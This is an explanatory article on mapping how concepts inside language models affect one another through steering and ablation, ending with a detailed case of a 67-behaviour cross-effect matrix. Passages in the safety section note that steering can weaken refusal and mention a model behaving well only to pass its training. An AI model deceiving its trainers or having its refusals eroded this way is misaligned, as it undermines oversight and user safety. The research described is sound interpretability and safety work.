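# Mapping how concepts inside a language model affect one another by causal intervention, and why the cost grows combinatorially

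## What a map of concept relations is made of

A map of concept relations is a table or graph that records how the concepts inside a language model affect one another. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Its intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers have linked many concepts, such as sentiment, refusal and the Golden Gate Bridge, to particular patterns in them. Researchers can strengthen or remove one of these patterns while the model runs and measure how other concepts and the model's output change. They build the map by repeating this for many concepts.

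Concept mapping is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the internal mechanisms of neural networks relate to their behaviour. Developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. Concept maps are one attempt to narrow that gap. The main difficulty is the number of tests they require, because concepts act in combination and a hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Much of the research therefore concerns which combinations are worth testing.

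### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to several thousand entries, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, works on each token's vector separately. Both parts compute a new vector and add it to the existing one, so that after each layer

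new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

This running sum is the residual stream. The Bau Lab, in its course notes, credits the idea to Anthropic's essay on a mathematical framework for transformer circuits. Whatever one component adds to the stream is available to every later component. After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts these scores into probabilities.

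The final vector is a sum, so researchers can work out how much each component contributed to a given score, provided they hold the rescaling fixed. Computation runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so an intervention at layer 10 cannot change anything at layer 9 in the same run.

### Concept directions

A concept direction is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a concept, so that moving the activations along it adds or removes that concept. The idea is older than the transformer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that in early word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests a single shared direction for gender. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard method to find directions for behaviours such as concision or refusal.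 The model is run on prompts that express the behaviour and on prompts that suppress it, and the direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), instead of several thousand, and the direction for "formal tone" is (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Their dot product, 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, measures how strongly the concept is present. Adding twice the direction to the activation gives (4.2, 5.6) and raises the dot product to 7. Adding a multiple of a concept direction while the model runs is called steering. Ablation removes a concept, for example by setting its value to zero.

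Researchers disagree about how widely this picture holds. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent only some features this way. The strong hypothesis has clear counterexamples, since some models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle. The weak one has many supporting cases, but success with one concept in one model does not guarantee success with other concepts or models, and much depends on how researchers define the concept. In a model of the board game Othello, linear probes (simple classifiers that estimate a concept from the activations) distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. A map built on directions can therefore miss or distort a concept that the model represents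 in some other shape, or that the researcher defines in a way that doesn't match the model's representation.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons, the coordinates of an activation, make poor units for a map because one neuron commonly responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have coordinates, so the concepts' directions overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, shows how this overlap distorts measurements. A measurement along the direction of concept A gives the amount of A plus, for every other active concept, the amount of that concept times the overlap of its direction with A's. The error is tolerable when few concepts are active at once, because most of the unwanted terms are then zero.

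A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the packing. Researchers train it on activations collected from one place in the model, and it rewrites each activation x in two steps:

- The encoder computes f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The list f is much longer than x, and most of its entries are zero.
- The decoder computes an approximation x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c, a sum of fixed directions d, each weighted by its entry in f, plus a constant.

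Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each direction d together with its number f is called a feature. The concept direction is d, and the activation f measures how strongly the concept is present on this token. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts on which its activation is highest.

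In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a relative of the SAE on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a dictionary of up to 30 million features. In networks of this type, they count on the order of a hundred active features per token position. Zhao treats an SAE as a way to propose a useful coordinate system, which experiments must then test. The dictionary is not the model's true list of concepts. Zhao notes that if two concepts always occur together in the training data, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them.

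### Why correlation is not enough

Running an SAE over a large body of text shows which features are active together. Suppose a feature for legal terms and a feature for formal tone are often active on the same tokens. The legal feature may strengthen the formal one at a later layer, or the other way round. Or a contract in the prompt may activate both by separate routes, in which case removing one would leave the other unchanged. The order of the layers can rule out one direction of influence, but not a common cause.

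Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily produce the refusal, because a concept at an earlier layer may drive both the activations and the refusal. To test the layer's influence, researchers intervene by overwriting the activation with a value they choose, leaving the rest of the computation intact, and comparing how often the model refuses. A change in that rate is evidence of influence under the conditions of the test, but not evidence that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompt.

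*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares predictions of the effect of removing a single feature in four models. Predictions from probes had the correct sign far less often than predictions from gradients, the local slopes of the model's output.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Hydra Effect* that neural networks are unusually good subjects for causal experiments. Unlike economists or physicians, researchers who study these networks know every parameter, can intervene as often as they like and can record every variable at once. But they don't know what the variables mean, which is why they work with concept directions and features.

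### Direct and total effects

Researchers measure a component's influence on the output in two standard ways. The total effect is the change in the output when they alter the component and let all later computation respond. The direct effect is the change when they alter the component but hold everything between it and the output at its original value.

Suppose component A adds 4 to the score of the word "Paris", and a later component B takes A's output and adds half of it, 2, for a score of 6. If A is set to zero and B is allowed to change, B also falls to zero and the score drops to 0, a total effect of −6. If A is set to zero but B is held at 2, the score drops only to 2, a direct effect of −4. The remaining −2 is A's indirect effect through B.

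The total effect can also be smaller in magnitude than the direct effect. If B instead subtracts half of A's output, the intact score is 4 − 2 = 2. Removing A then lowers the score from 2 to 0, a total effect of −2, while the direct effect is still −4. McGrath and colleagues found that the two measures did not match in most layers of a model with 7 billion parameters, partly because later layers compensated for the ablation (self-repair, or the hydra effect).

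The right measure for a map depends on how the map will be used. Someone steering a model needs total effects, because the later layers will respond in deployment as they do in the experiment. Someone reconstructing a computation wants direct effects. In the graphs that Ameisen and colleagues draw, an edge is a direct effect of one feature on another, and an indirect effect appears as a path with several steps.

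### Similarity, cross-effect and interaction

Researchers use the word "relation" for at least three different things, and two concepts can have any one of them without the others.

*Similarity of directions* is a geometric relation, usually measured by the cosine. For directions of length one, the cosine equals their dot product, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the toy case above, if the direction for "legal terms" is (1, 0), its cosine with formal tone is 0.6, and adding 2 units of formal tone raises the measurement for legal terms by 2 × 0.6, from 3 to 4.2. The cosine therefore determines how far the other measurement moves at the layer of the intervention, but not how later layers transform that change. A cosine near zero is weak evidence of independence, because even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lee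 and colleagues raise this point against some claims in the literature.

A *cross-effect* is the change in concept B when researchers intervene on concept A alone. Measuring it takes one intervention and one readout, which is whatever they measure afterwards, such as a later feature, a probe, an output score or a judge's rating of the text. A's effect on B can differ from B's effect on A. In one of the models that Ong and colleagues studied, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity could not have predicted this difference, because it is the same in both directions.

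An *interaction* is the part of a joint intervention's effect that the single effects do not account for. For a pair it is

interaction(A, B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B).

Measuring an interaction between two concepts requires intervening on each one separately and on both together. The readout is usually a third quantity, such as the score of an answer. The table gives three cases in which the intact model scores 10.

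| Case | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add | 8 (−2) | 7 (−3) | 5 (−5) | −5 + 2 + 3 = 0 |
| Either concept is enough | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 4 (−6) | −6 + 0 + 0 = −6 |
| Both concepts are necessary | 4 (−6) | 4 (−6) | 4 (−6) | −6 + 6 + 6 = +6 |

In the middle row, removing either concept alone changes nothing, so someone who tests concepts one at a time could easily conclude, wrongly, that neither matters.

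Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, write the same quantity in terms of the features they keep: the score with both A and B, minus the score with only A, minus the score with only B, plus the score with neither. For the middle row this again gives 10 − 10 − 10 + 4 = −6, so removing features from the intact model gives the same result as starting without them and restoring them. The interaction of A and B can change when a third feature is absent, so Ma and colleagues average it over many states of the other features. Triples and larger groups have their own interaction terms.

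Concepts can interact even though an SAE's decoder adds its features together, because that addition holds only at the layer where the SAE sits. Suppose a later unit outputs A + B − 5 when that is positive and zero otherwise. If A and B are both 4, the unit outputs 3. Removing either concept, or both, brings the output to 0, so the interaction is −3 + 3 + 3 = +3. Ma and colleagues prove that interactions vanish if the computation from the SAE's layer to the readout is linear, apart from a constant, over the tested activations.

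That result covers features at a single layer. Across layers, an interaction can appear even when everything is linear. In the first "Paris" example, where B adds half of A's output, removing A lowers the score by 6, removing B lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 6, so the interaction is −6 + 6 + 2 = +2. The interaction arises because the 2 points that pass from A through B count in both A's total effect and B's. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) applies the same comparison to whole components, setting the measured effect of ablating an attention head and an MLP together against the sum of their separate effects.

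### What such a map is for

The most immediate use of a table of cross-effects is to look up the likely side effects of steering beforehand. Developers like steering because it changes a model's behaviour without retraining, but it seldom changes only one behaviour. Ong and colleagues cite findings that a more concise model can also seem less expert, and that steering toward benign compliance or a particular output style can weaken refusal. Developers usually discover such effects afterwards, on a few metrics chosen by hand.

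Maps also help to explain behaviour that no single feature accounts for. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group" and it completed the acronym with "DAG", their graph traced the answer to features for the first letters of three words and to features for being inside an acronym. They then perturbed features and checked whether others responded as such graphs implied. Across their prompts, the responses generally matched the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. If we assume that the effects of the features in such an explanation add, any interaction among them introduces an error.

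The last use concerns safety. Researchers have found directions in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, sycophancy and security vulnerabilities in code, and a developer would want to know which other concepts affect them. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests do not reliably catch the worst failures, such as a model that behaves well only to pass its training, though they leave open whether looking inside models makes them safer. Measuring a cross-effect would show whether making a model friendlier also makes it more willing to help with a harmful request. Interactions matter when developers apply several changes together, because two changes that each leave refusal intact may weaken it in combination.

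## Intervening on one concept and reading the others

Researchers fill one row of a table of cross-effects by changing one concept in a running model and recording what happens to every other concept on their list. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering each behaviour and measuring the other six gives 7 × 6 = 42 entries for each layer of each model. The entries depend on the researchers' choice of direction, type of intervention, location, strength, readout, prompts and controls.

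### The direction

Researchers usually take the direction for concept A from an SAE, a difference of means or a probe. An SAE gives thousands of candidate directions, including some for concepts nobody thought to look for, but their names are guesses. A difference of means starts from a concept the researcher has defined and suits broad behaviours such as refusal, but it also picks up anything else that differs between the two groups of prompts being compared, such as their length. A probe gives a direction that predicts the concept, but the model may not use that direction.

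In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that a trained probe classified concepts in Google's model Gemma-2-2B with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. A better predictor of steering's effect was a check that applies the model's final matrix to an earlier layer's activations and tests whether the correct next token already has the highest score. Across 24 pairs of answers, such as odd against even, the best accuracy on this check had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect. Part of that correlation is trivial, because concepts that score zero on the check also can't be steered. Without those concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models.

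Other easily measured signs are worse predictors of a direction's causal effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found that the distance between the two groups' activations explained almost none of the variation in steering success (R² = 0.002). *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) found that the features most selective for a particular name tended to have less causal effect than moderately selective ones. Researchers therefore need to intervene on a direction to establish that it has a causal effect.

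### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose a feature has an activation of 6 on the current token, an average of 0.5 over many texts, and 3 on some other prompt. The researcher can change it in several ways:

- Zero ablation sets it to 0. This is a natural value for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most tokens, but often an unnatural one for an attention head.
- Mean ablation sets it to 0.5. This removes what is specific to the current input and keeps the usual level.
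- Resample ablation sets it to 3, the value from a randomly chosen input. The model does produce such values, but the result varies with the draw, so researchers average over several.
- Patching also copies a value from another input, but from one chosen to differ in a single respect.
- Steering adds to the activation, for example raising it from 6 to 10, or subtracts from it.

Patching is the most precise method when suitable pairs of prompts exist. Munigety gave GPT-2, a small model, unfinished sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives an object to the other, so the next word should be the recipient's name. Copying the output of one attention head between prompts that differed only in the names carried over the whole preference for the right name. It is much harder to write two prompts that differ only in a concept such as "friendliness".

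Ablation tests whether the model needs a feature, so it can miss a real influence. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant, four role-play personas and the characters in stories it writes. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was tied to. They explain that an SAE often splits one concept over several features, so removing one leaves the others in place. The model also reads the same information at more than one token, so when an ablation removes it at one position, the model can derive it again at another. Munigety's results fit this account. Ablating a name feature lowered the correct name's lead by 0.7 logits, out of an average lead of 3.73, but ablating fifteen such features together still left the model correct on 98% of prompts. Later layers can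 also compensate for an ablation, an effect called self-repair, which can hide more of a feature's influence.

Danilov and colleagues therefore used steering, which adds or subtracts signal along one feature's direction. Adding signal can bring out a behaviour even if other features also carry it, and subtracting signal can reveal behaviour the feature suppresses. At layer 9 they found 27 features that made text more literary. Steering six of these negatively made the prose plainer and also brought back the assistant's own voice, with comments on the story or offers of help in the middle of a role-play. From such effects and the features' activation patterns, they concluded that the personas keep a core of assistant features that story characters lack.

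The objection to steering is that it can push activations outside the range the model normally produces, so that the response reveals little about how the model ordinarily works. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a small network where this happens. The network has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if any of them is active. Natural A inputs activate only the first or second unit. Adding the difference of means to one of the B inputs moves it to class A, as intended, but does so by activating the third unit, which no natural input activates. An experimenter who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the vector had reproduced the natural mechanism.

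Patching can also move activations outside their natural distribution. If a class of activations fills a circle of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of its rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also measured such departures in real models for three common methods, including mean differences and SAE reconstructions. They add that a departure is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect what later layers compute.

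Straight-line steering also has a problem when the model arranges a concept along a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model's predictions from a bell curve centred on 300 towards one centred on 700. Halfway, at 500, the predictions were much too spread out, because the straight path had left the curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead moves activations along the curve, which requires mapping the curve first.

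So if ablating one concept has no effect on another, that is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. An effect that appears only under strong steering is also weak evidence that the relation matters in normal use. Danilov and colleagues accept this limit and interpret only the direction and consistency of their effects, not their size.

### Layer, tokens and dose

A cross-effect can develop only in the layers after the intervention. Danilov and colleagues steered at layers 9, 17 and 22 of their 34-layer model and dropped layer 29, where only five layers remained and steering had little effect on the text. Raj tried every layer and kept the one with the largest effect in both directions. The best layers were 35 to 52% of the way through three models and 63 to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Billa had to steer factual concepts at even later layers. Steering Gemma-2-2B from London to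 Paris worked at layer 22 of 26 but failed in the middle layers. No single layer suits every concept, so a map that uses one layer throughout will show some effects as absent only because the layer was a poor choice.

The effect of steering also depends on which tokens are steered. Raj steered from the start of the answer, while Danilov and colleagues steered every token. Some of Danilov's features could make the assistant interrupt an established role-play, but only if the steering covered at least part of a new user message, so steering only the answer would not have revealed this effect.

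To make doses comparable across layers and models, Raj divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations at that layer:

dose = ‖added vector‖ / average ‖activation‖.

Adding a vector of length 2 to the activation (3, 4), which has length 5, is a dose of 0.4. Raj used a dose of 0.20 for all 42 pairs. Danilov and colleagues measured doses against the feature's own peak activation, which shows how far an intervention exceeds the feature's natural activation. They added or subtracted twice the peak to produce effects that were easy to read in text, and used a quarter and a half of the average peak for measurements inside the model.

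A dose is too large when the text repeats itself, turns into strings of punctuation or never ends, when unrelated abilities suffer, or when steering in opposite directions has the same effect. Raj allowed only doses that appeared to lower scores on each of three general benchmarks by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then retested them on new questions. With the 1-point limit, only 37.5% of the chosen doses still had their effect and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% with the 3-point limit. But doses chosen under the 3-point limit lowered accuracy on a separate mathematics test by about 10 points on average, although most individual drops were within the margin of error.

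### How effects change with the dose

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, work out what happens in a simplified model as steering strength increases. They assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens, that a prompt contains only one concept, and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. For each token z, they define M(z), which measures on a logarithmic scale how much more likely z is after prompts that express the target concept than after contrasting prompts. Steering with strength α then multiplies the probability of z by exp(αM(z)) and rescales the probabilities so they sum to one.

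A token therefore becomes more likely as long as its M is above the current probability-weighted average. Steering raises that average by shifting probability towards tokens with high M, so the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then declines. Off-target tokens peak before target tokens. The probability of the target concept as a whole keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.

An invented case with three tokens shows why this matters for a map.

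| Token | M | Unsteered | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Opposite | −2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

The cross-effect on the neutral token is +0.07 at the lower strength and −0.16 at the higher one. A researcher who tested only one strength would not see that the sign changes.

The theory allows several outcomes for off-target concepts. Those least associated with the target become less probable across the whole range of steering strengths. For concepts with neither the highest nor the lowest values of M, the limit in the theorem shows that probability approaches zero at extreme strengths of either sign, although the accompanying text describes a return to the unsteered value. An earlier theory predicted that off-target concepts would stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the theories disagree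 because of their models' assumptions, and accept that concepts nearly perpendicular to the steering direction may not change.

The theory also predicts that, for small α, the model's average prediction error grows by ½Vα², where V is the average variance of M over the tokens the model might produce. Halving α therefore cuts this damage to a quarter. In a real transformer, the damage levels off at very large α because the model rescales its final vector. The steering vector then dominates the final vector, and the output becomes the same whatever the prompt. Experiments on eleven language models showed the U-shaped damage and, for most concepts, the S-shaped rise. The exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most likely output.

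Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the damage within a set limit. For a map, it makes sense to use at least two strengths from that range to show whether an effect changes sign.

### The readout

Features at a later layer take the least compute to read, because one pass through the model gives thousands of them. A probe or another fixed direction works at every layer without an SAE, but steering changes its reading directly if its direction overlaps with the steered one. Danilov and colleagues corrected for this when they measured how far steering moved the model along an axis from assistant to persona. They steered with 40 random SAE features, fitted a line that predicted each shift from the feature's cosine with the axis, and counted only the movement beyond what the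 line predicted.

Output scores are closer to behaviour. Raj gave the model two answers, one showing the behaviour and one opposing it, and measured the probability of the first. This needs no text generation, but it forces a choice that may never arise in conversation. Alternatively, the model can write freely and another language model can judge the result. The judge then needs to be checked, and in the persona study its verdict on whether a text showed an effect matched a human annotator's about 92% of the time.

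The measured effect of steering can depend on the choice of readout. Raj took steering doses that worked on two-choice questions, applied them to free-text answers, and had a judge score the text from 0 to 4. The sycophancy result carried over, with average scores of 1.35 under negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. But steering in either direction lowered the refusal score and raised the hallucination score, the latter from 1.86 to about 2.08. Raj did not check the judge against human ratings and used 24 prompts per behaviour, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, an entry such as "A increases refusal" is incomplete unless it states how refusal was measured.

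### The prompts

A concept can't show an effect on a prompt that gives it no reason to appear. Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, and a prompt about the weather gives a model nothing to refuse. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which steered a model towards using analogies, tested negative steering on prompts that naturally elicit them, and the analogy score fell from 3.22 to 2.41. The score would have had little room to fall on prompts that don't elicit analogies.

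Danilov and colleagues used twelve prompts, of which four were about the assistant's identity, four assigned a role and four asked for a story. Several features that made personas offer help or reassurance had no such effect on story characters, so a map built only from story prompts would have missed those effects.

Rewording a prompt can also change an intervention's effect. When Munigety rephrased the sentences about giving, the name features still became active, but ablating them had much less effect. Grant and colleagues describe the opposite danger, in which an intervention looks harmless in every tested context but changes the output in another. Nobody can test every context, so an entry in the map is established only for the kinds of prompt used to test it.

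### Controls and repeats

Adding almost any large enough vector changes a model's output somehow, so the usual control is to add random vectors of the same length. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, random vectors left the score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered one readout by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at its two highest strengths.

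Consistency alone doesn't rule out a random effect either. Danilov and colleagues ran the same test on 50 random directions per layer as on their features, requiring a visible effect in at least 10 of 12 texts in at least two groups. At layer 9, 72% of the random directions passed. The real features differed in the content of their effects. Most of the random directions that passed had effects too mixed to classify, and none brought out the assistant.

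Directions for other concepts are a stricter control than random directions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a vector for a chosen task with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the chosen vector had an effect of 0.82 and the others at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the chosen vector's effect of 0.54 would have looked specific to the task if compared only with a random vector's 0.18, but three of the structured comparison vectors reached 0.61 to 0.67.

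Raj added two further controls: directions computed after randomly swapping the examples' labels, and random directions scaled to disturb unrelated outputs as much as the real one did. The real directions shifted their target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all the controls stayed near zero. This is evidence that the directions affect their targets, but each cross-effect needs its own comparison with controls, because a direction can be specific to A and still move B no more than a random direction would.

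When a model samples its words at random, repeated generations help distinguish a real effect from chance. Danilov and colleagues generated three texts for each combination of prompt and steering sign, one using the most likely word at each step and two using random sampling, which gave 12 × 2 × 3 = 72 texts per feature.

### One row from start to finish

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know how formal tone affects legal vocabulary, refusal and warmth. She steers an SAE feature for formal tone at layer 12 of a 30-layer model, applying doses of 0.1 and 0.3 at every token. Her 40 prompts are requests for advice that could involve the law, and some are borderline enough for the model to refuse.

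She measures legal vocabulary by a feature at layer 20, refusal by the probability of the refusing answer in a two-choice question, and warmth by a judge's score from 0 to 4. She generates each text three times and repeats the whole procedure with 20 random directions of the same length. The effect is the steered value minus the average for the random directions.

| Readout | Unsteered | Steered, 0.1 | Random, 0.1 | Effect, 0.1 | Steered, 0.3 | Random, 0.3 | Effect, 0.3 |
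|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal feature | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | +0.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 | +1.1 |
| Refusal probability | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 | +0.03 | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| Warmth | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | −0.7 |

At a dose of 0.3, one text in eight repeats itself, and even random directions lower warmth by half a point. She considers that dose too large and fills in the row with the effects measured at 0.1, where legal rises by 0.5, refusal rises by 0.03, and warmth falls by 0.3.

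At that dose, the 20 random directions gave refusal probabilities between 0.26 and 0.34. The steered value of 0.33 falls within that range, so she marks the entry as undetermined. The steered values for the legal feature and for warmth fall outside their random ranges. If formal tone were no different from a random direction, each readout would still have a 2 in 21 chance, about 10%, of falling outside its range. This is tolerable for three readouts, but with 300 she would expect nearly 30 false relations and would need many more random directions. She also checks that the legal feature's direction barely overlaps with the one she steered. If the two overlapped more, the +0.5 could be the intervention itself, measured eight layers later.

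## A worked case: steering 67 behaviours and measuring each on all the others

Ong and colleagues repeated this procedure for 67 behaviours in three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each model toward one behaviour at a time, and another language model scored the resulting texts on all 67. The results form a cross-effect matrix for each model, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

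### Measuring the matrix

The 67 behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety, and include using analogies, writing unit tests unasked and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues computed a steering direction as a difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts. They then checked that steering along it moved the behaviour's own score the right way. In each Gemma model, 52 directions passed, compared with 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. A behaviour without a working direction could still serve as a column, since its score could be measured while other behaviours were steered.

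The 96 prompts came from six contexts, with 16 in each, so that most behaviours had a chance to appear. They included ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight."), broken code, angry customers and hacking questions whose intent was unclear.

For each direction, the researchers found the widest range of doses that still produced coherent text. They measured dose as Raj did, as a fraction of the typical activation length. The ranges reached at most ±0.06 in Gemma-3-4B and ±0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, so effect sizes are comparable only within a model. The model wrote four texts per prompt at each of five evenly spaced doses. With 67 directions and 96 prompts, that makes 128,640 texts per model. At the rates the researchers report, generating and scoring them takes roughly 180 to 210 GPU-hours.

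The judge, Gemma-4-31B, rated nearly all behaviours from 1 to 4, following a rubric with an example for each level. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores as the dose increased. Suppose the average scores at doses of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.6. The best line rises by 15 points per unit of dose, which is 0.6 points over the whole range of 0.04. The matrix entry is the average slope over the 96 prompts, and multiplying it by the width of the dose range gives the total change in score:

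change in B when steering A = width of A's dose range × average slope of B's score.

A straight line can miss an effect that changes sign with the dose. Among the significant entries, a test rejected the straight line in 12 to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but a curve improved the fit only slightly. If an effect goes the same way at both ends of the range, its slope is near zero, so the matrix would show no effect.

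Ong and colleagues tested more than 3,000 entries per model, so they used a correction that keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant entries below 5%. They built the matrix twice from separate halves of the prompts, and the two versions had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated dose, but this control covered six cells with one random seed.

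### What the matrix contains

On average, steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. In Gemma-3-4B, 33% of the tested entries were significant, compared with 49% and 50% in the other two models. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, about twice the smallest change the design could detect. The table shows some of the largest changes in Gemma-3-4B.

| Steered behaviour | Measured behaviour | Change in score |
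|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Working toward a resolution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Making code more secure | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |

Most of these changes concern how much the model elaborates. In all three models, a single pattern running from elaborate to terse answers explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Each entry in this pattern is the product of how far the steered behaviour pushes the model toward elaboration and how strongly the measured behaviour responds.

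Any matrix is a sum of patterns of this kind, each with a strength σ. Ong and colleagues estimate how many patterns matter with the participation ratio:

effective dimensions = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …).

The measure equals 5 for five equally strong patterns and 1 for a single pattern. After the columns were rescaled to the same spread, so that a few sensitive behaviours could not dominate, it was 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 for randomly shuffled matrices. The hundreds of side effects therefore come from a few shared patterns.

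The dominant pattern does not seem to arise simply from the judge giving longer texts higher marks on many behaviours. It remained after the researchers corrected the scores for length, and changes in length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects. Among unsteered texts, the strongest pattern in the judge's scores explained only 9 to 10% of the variance.

The dominant pattern, an axis from terse to elaborate, is still a poor substitute for the full matrix, because in 43 to 50% of the significant entries most of the effect comes from something else. Refusal and the withholding of dangerous detail follow the dominant pattern closely in Qwen2.5-7B, while safety effects in the Gemma models come mainly from other patterns, so a developer can't assume that a side effect on refusal in one model will appear in another.

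### Asymmetry and the failure of similarity scores

Thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure affect each other in opposite directions, and such pairs are common. In the three models, Ong and colleagues found 39, 95 and 53 pairs in which both effects were significant but had opposite signs. These made up 18 to 26% of all pairs with two significant effects. A further test that required both signs to hold confirmed 174 of the 182 pairs with enough data.

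Such pairs are a problem for the usual way of guessing side effects, which is to compare the two steering directions. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) argues that directions for unrelated concepts are probably close to perpendicular, so steering along one should have little effect on the other. Related concepts may overlap (coordination and power have a correlation of 0.87), so the paper transforms their directions to make them perpendicular.

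But cosine similarity is symmetric, so any effect predicted from this score alone is the same in both directions. Suppose steering A raises B by 0.4, while steering B lowers A by 0.2. The single prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, +0.1, which is off by 0.3 for both effects and has the wrong sign for the second. Any other symmetric score would have the same limitation.

The two signs agree in the other 74 to 82% of these pairs, so a symmetric score could in principle do well, but cosine similarity did badly. Ong and colleagues left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a line from cosine to effect on the rest, and predicted the left-out behaviour's row and column. Cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best of several variants, which adjusts for all the directions leaning the same way, reached 23% in Gemma-3-12B. In Qwen2.5-7B plain cosine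 was best, and choosing the right variant would require measuring the matrix first.

The failure also affects a common safety check, in which developers take a low cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction as a sign that steering won't affect refusal. The correlation between this cosine and the measured effect on refusal was slightly negative in all three models, and the confidence intervals excluded correlations above 0.19.

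Similarity predicts steering effects better among closely related concepts. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rate stories after each sentence, for example on how happy or sad they were. The concepts were six emotions, six genres and six arbitrary concepts. From the ratings they built a low-dimensional space in which concepts that applied to similar passages lay close together. They then steered each concept and measured the ratings of the others. Steering toward sadness raised anger and lowered happiness, as their positions in the space suggested. The correlation between distance and steering effect was 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres, but distance did not predict the effects for the arbitrary concepts.

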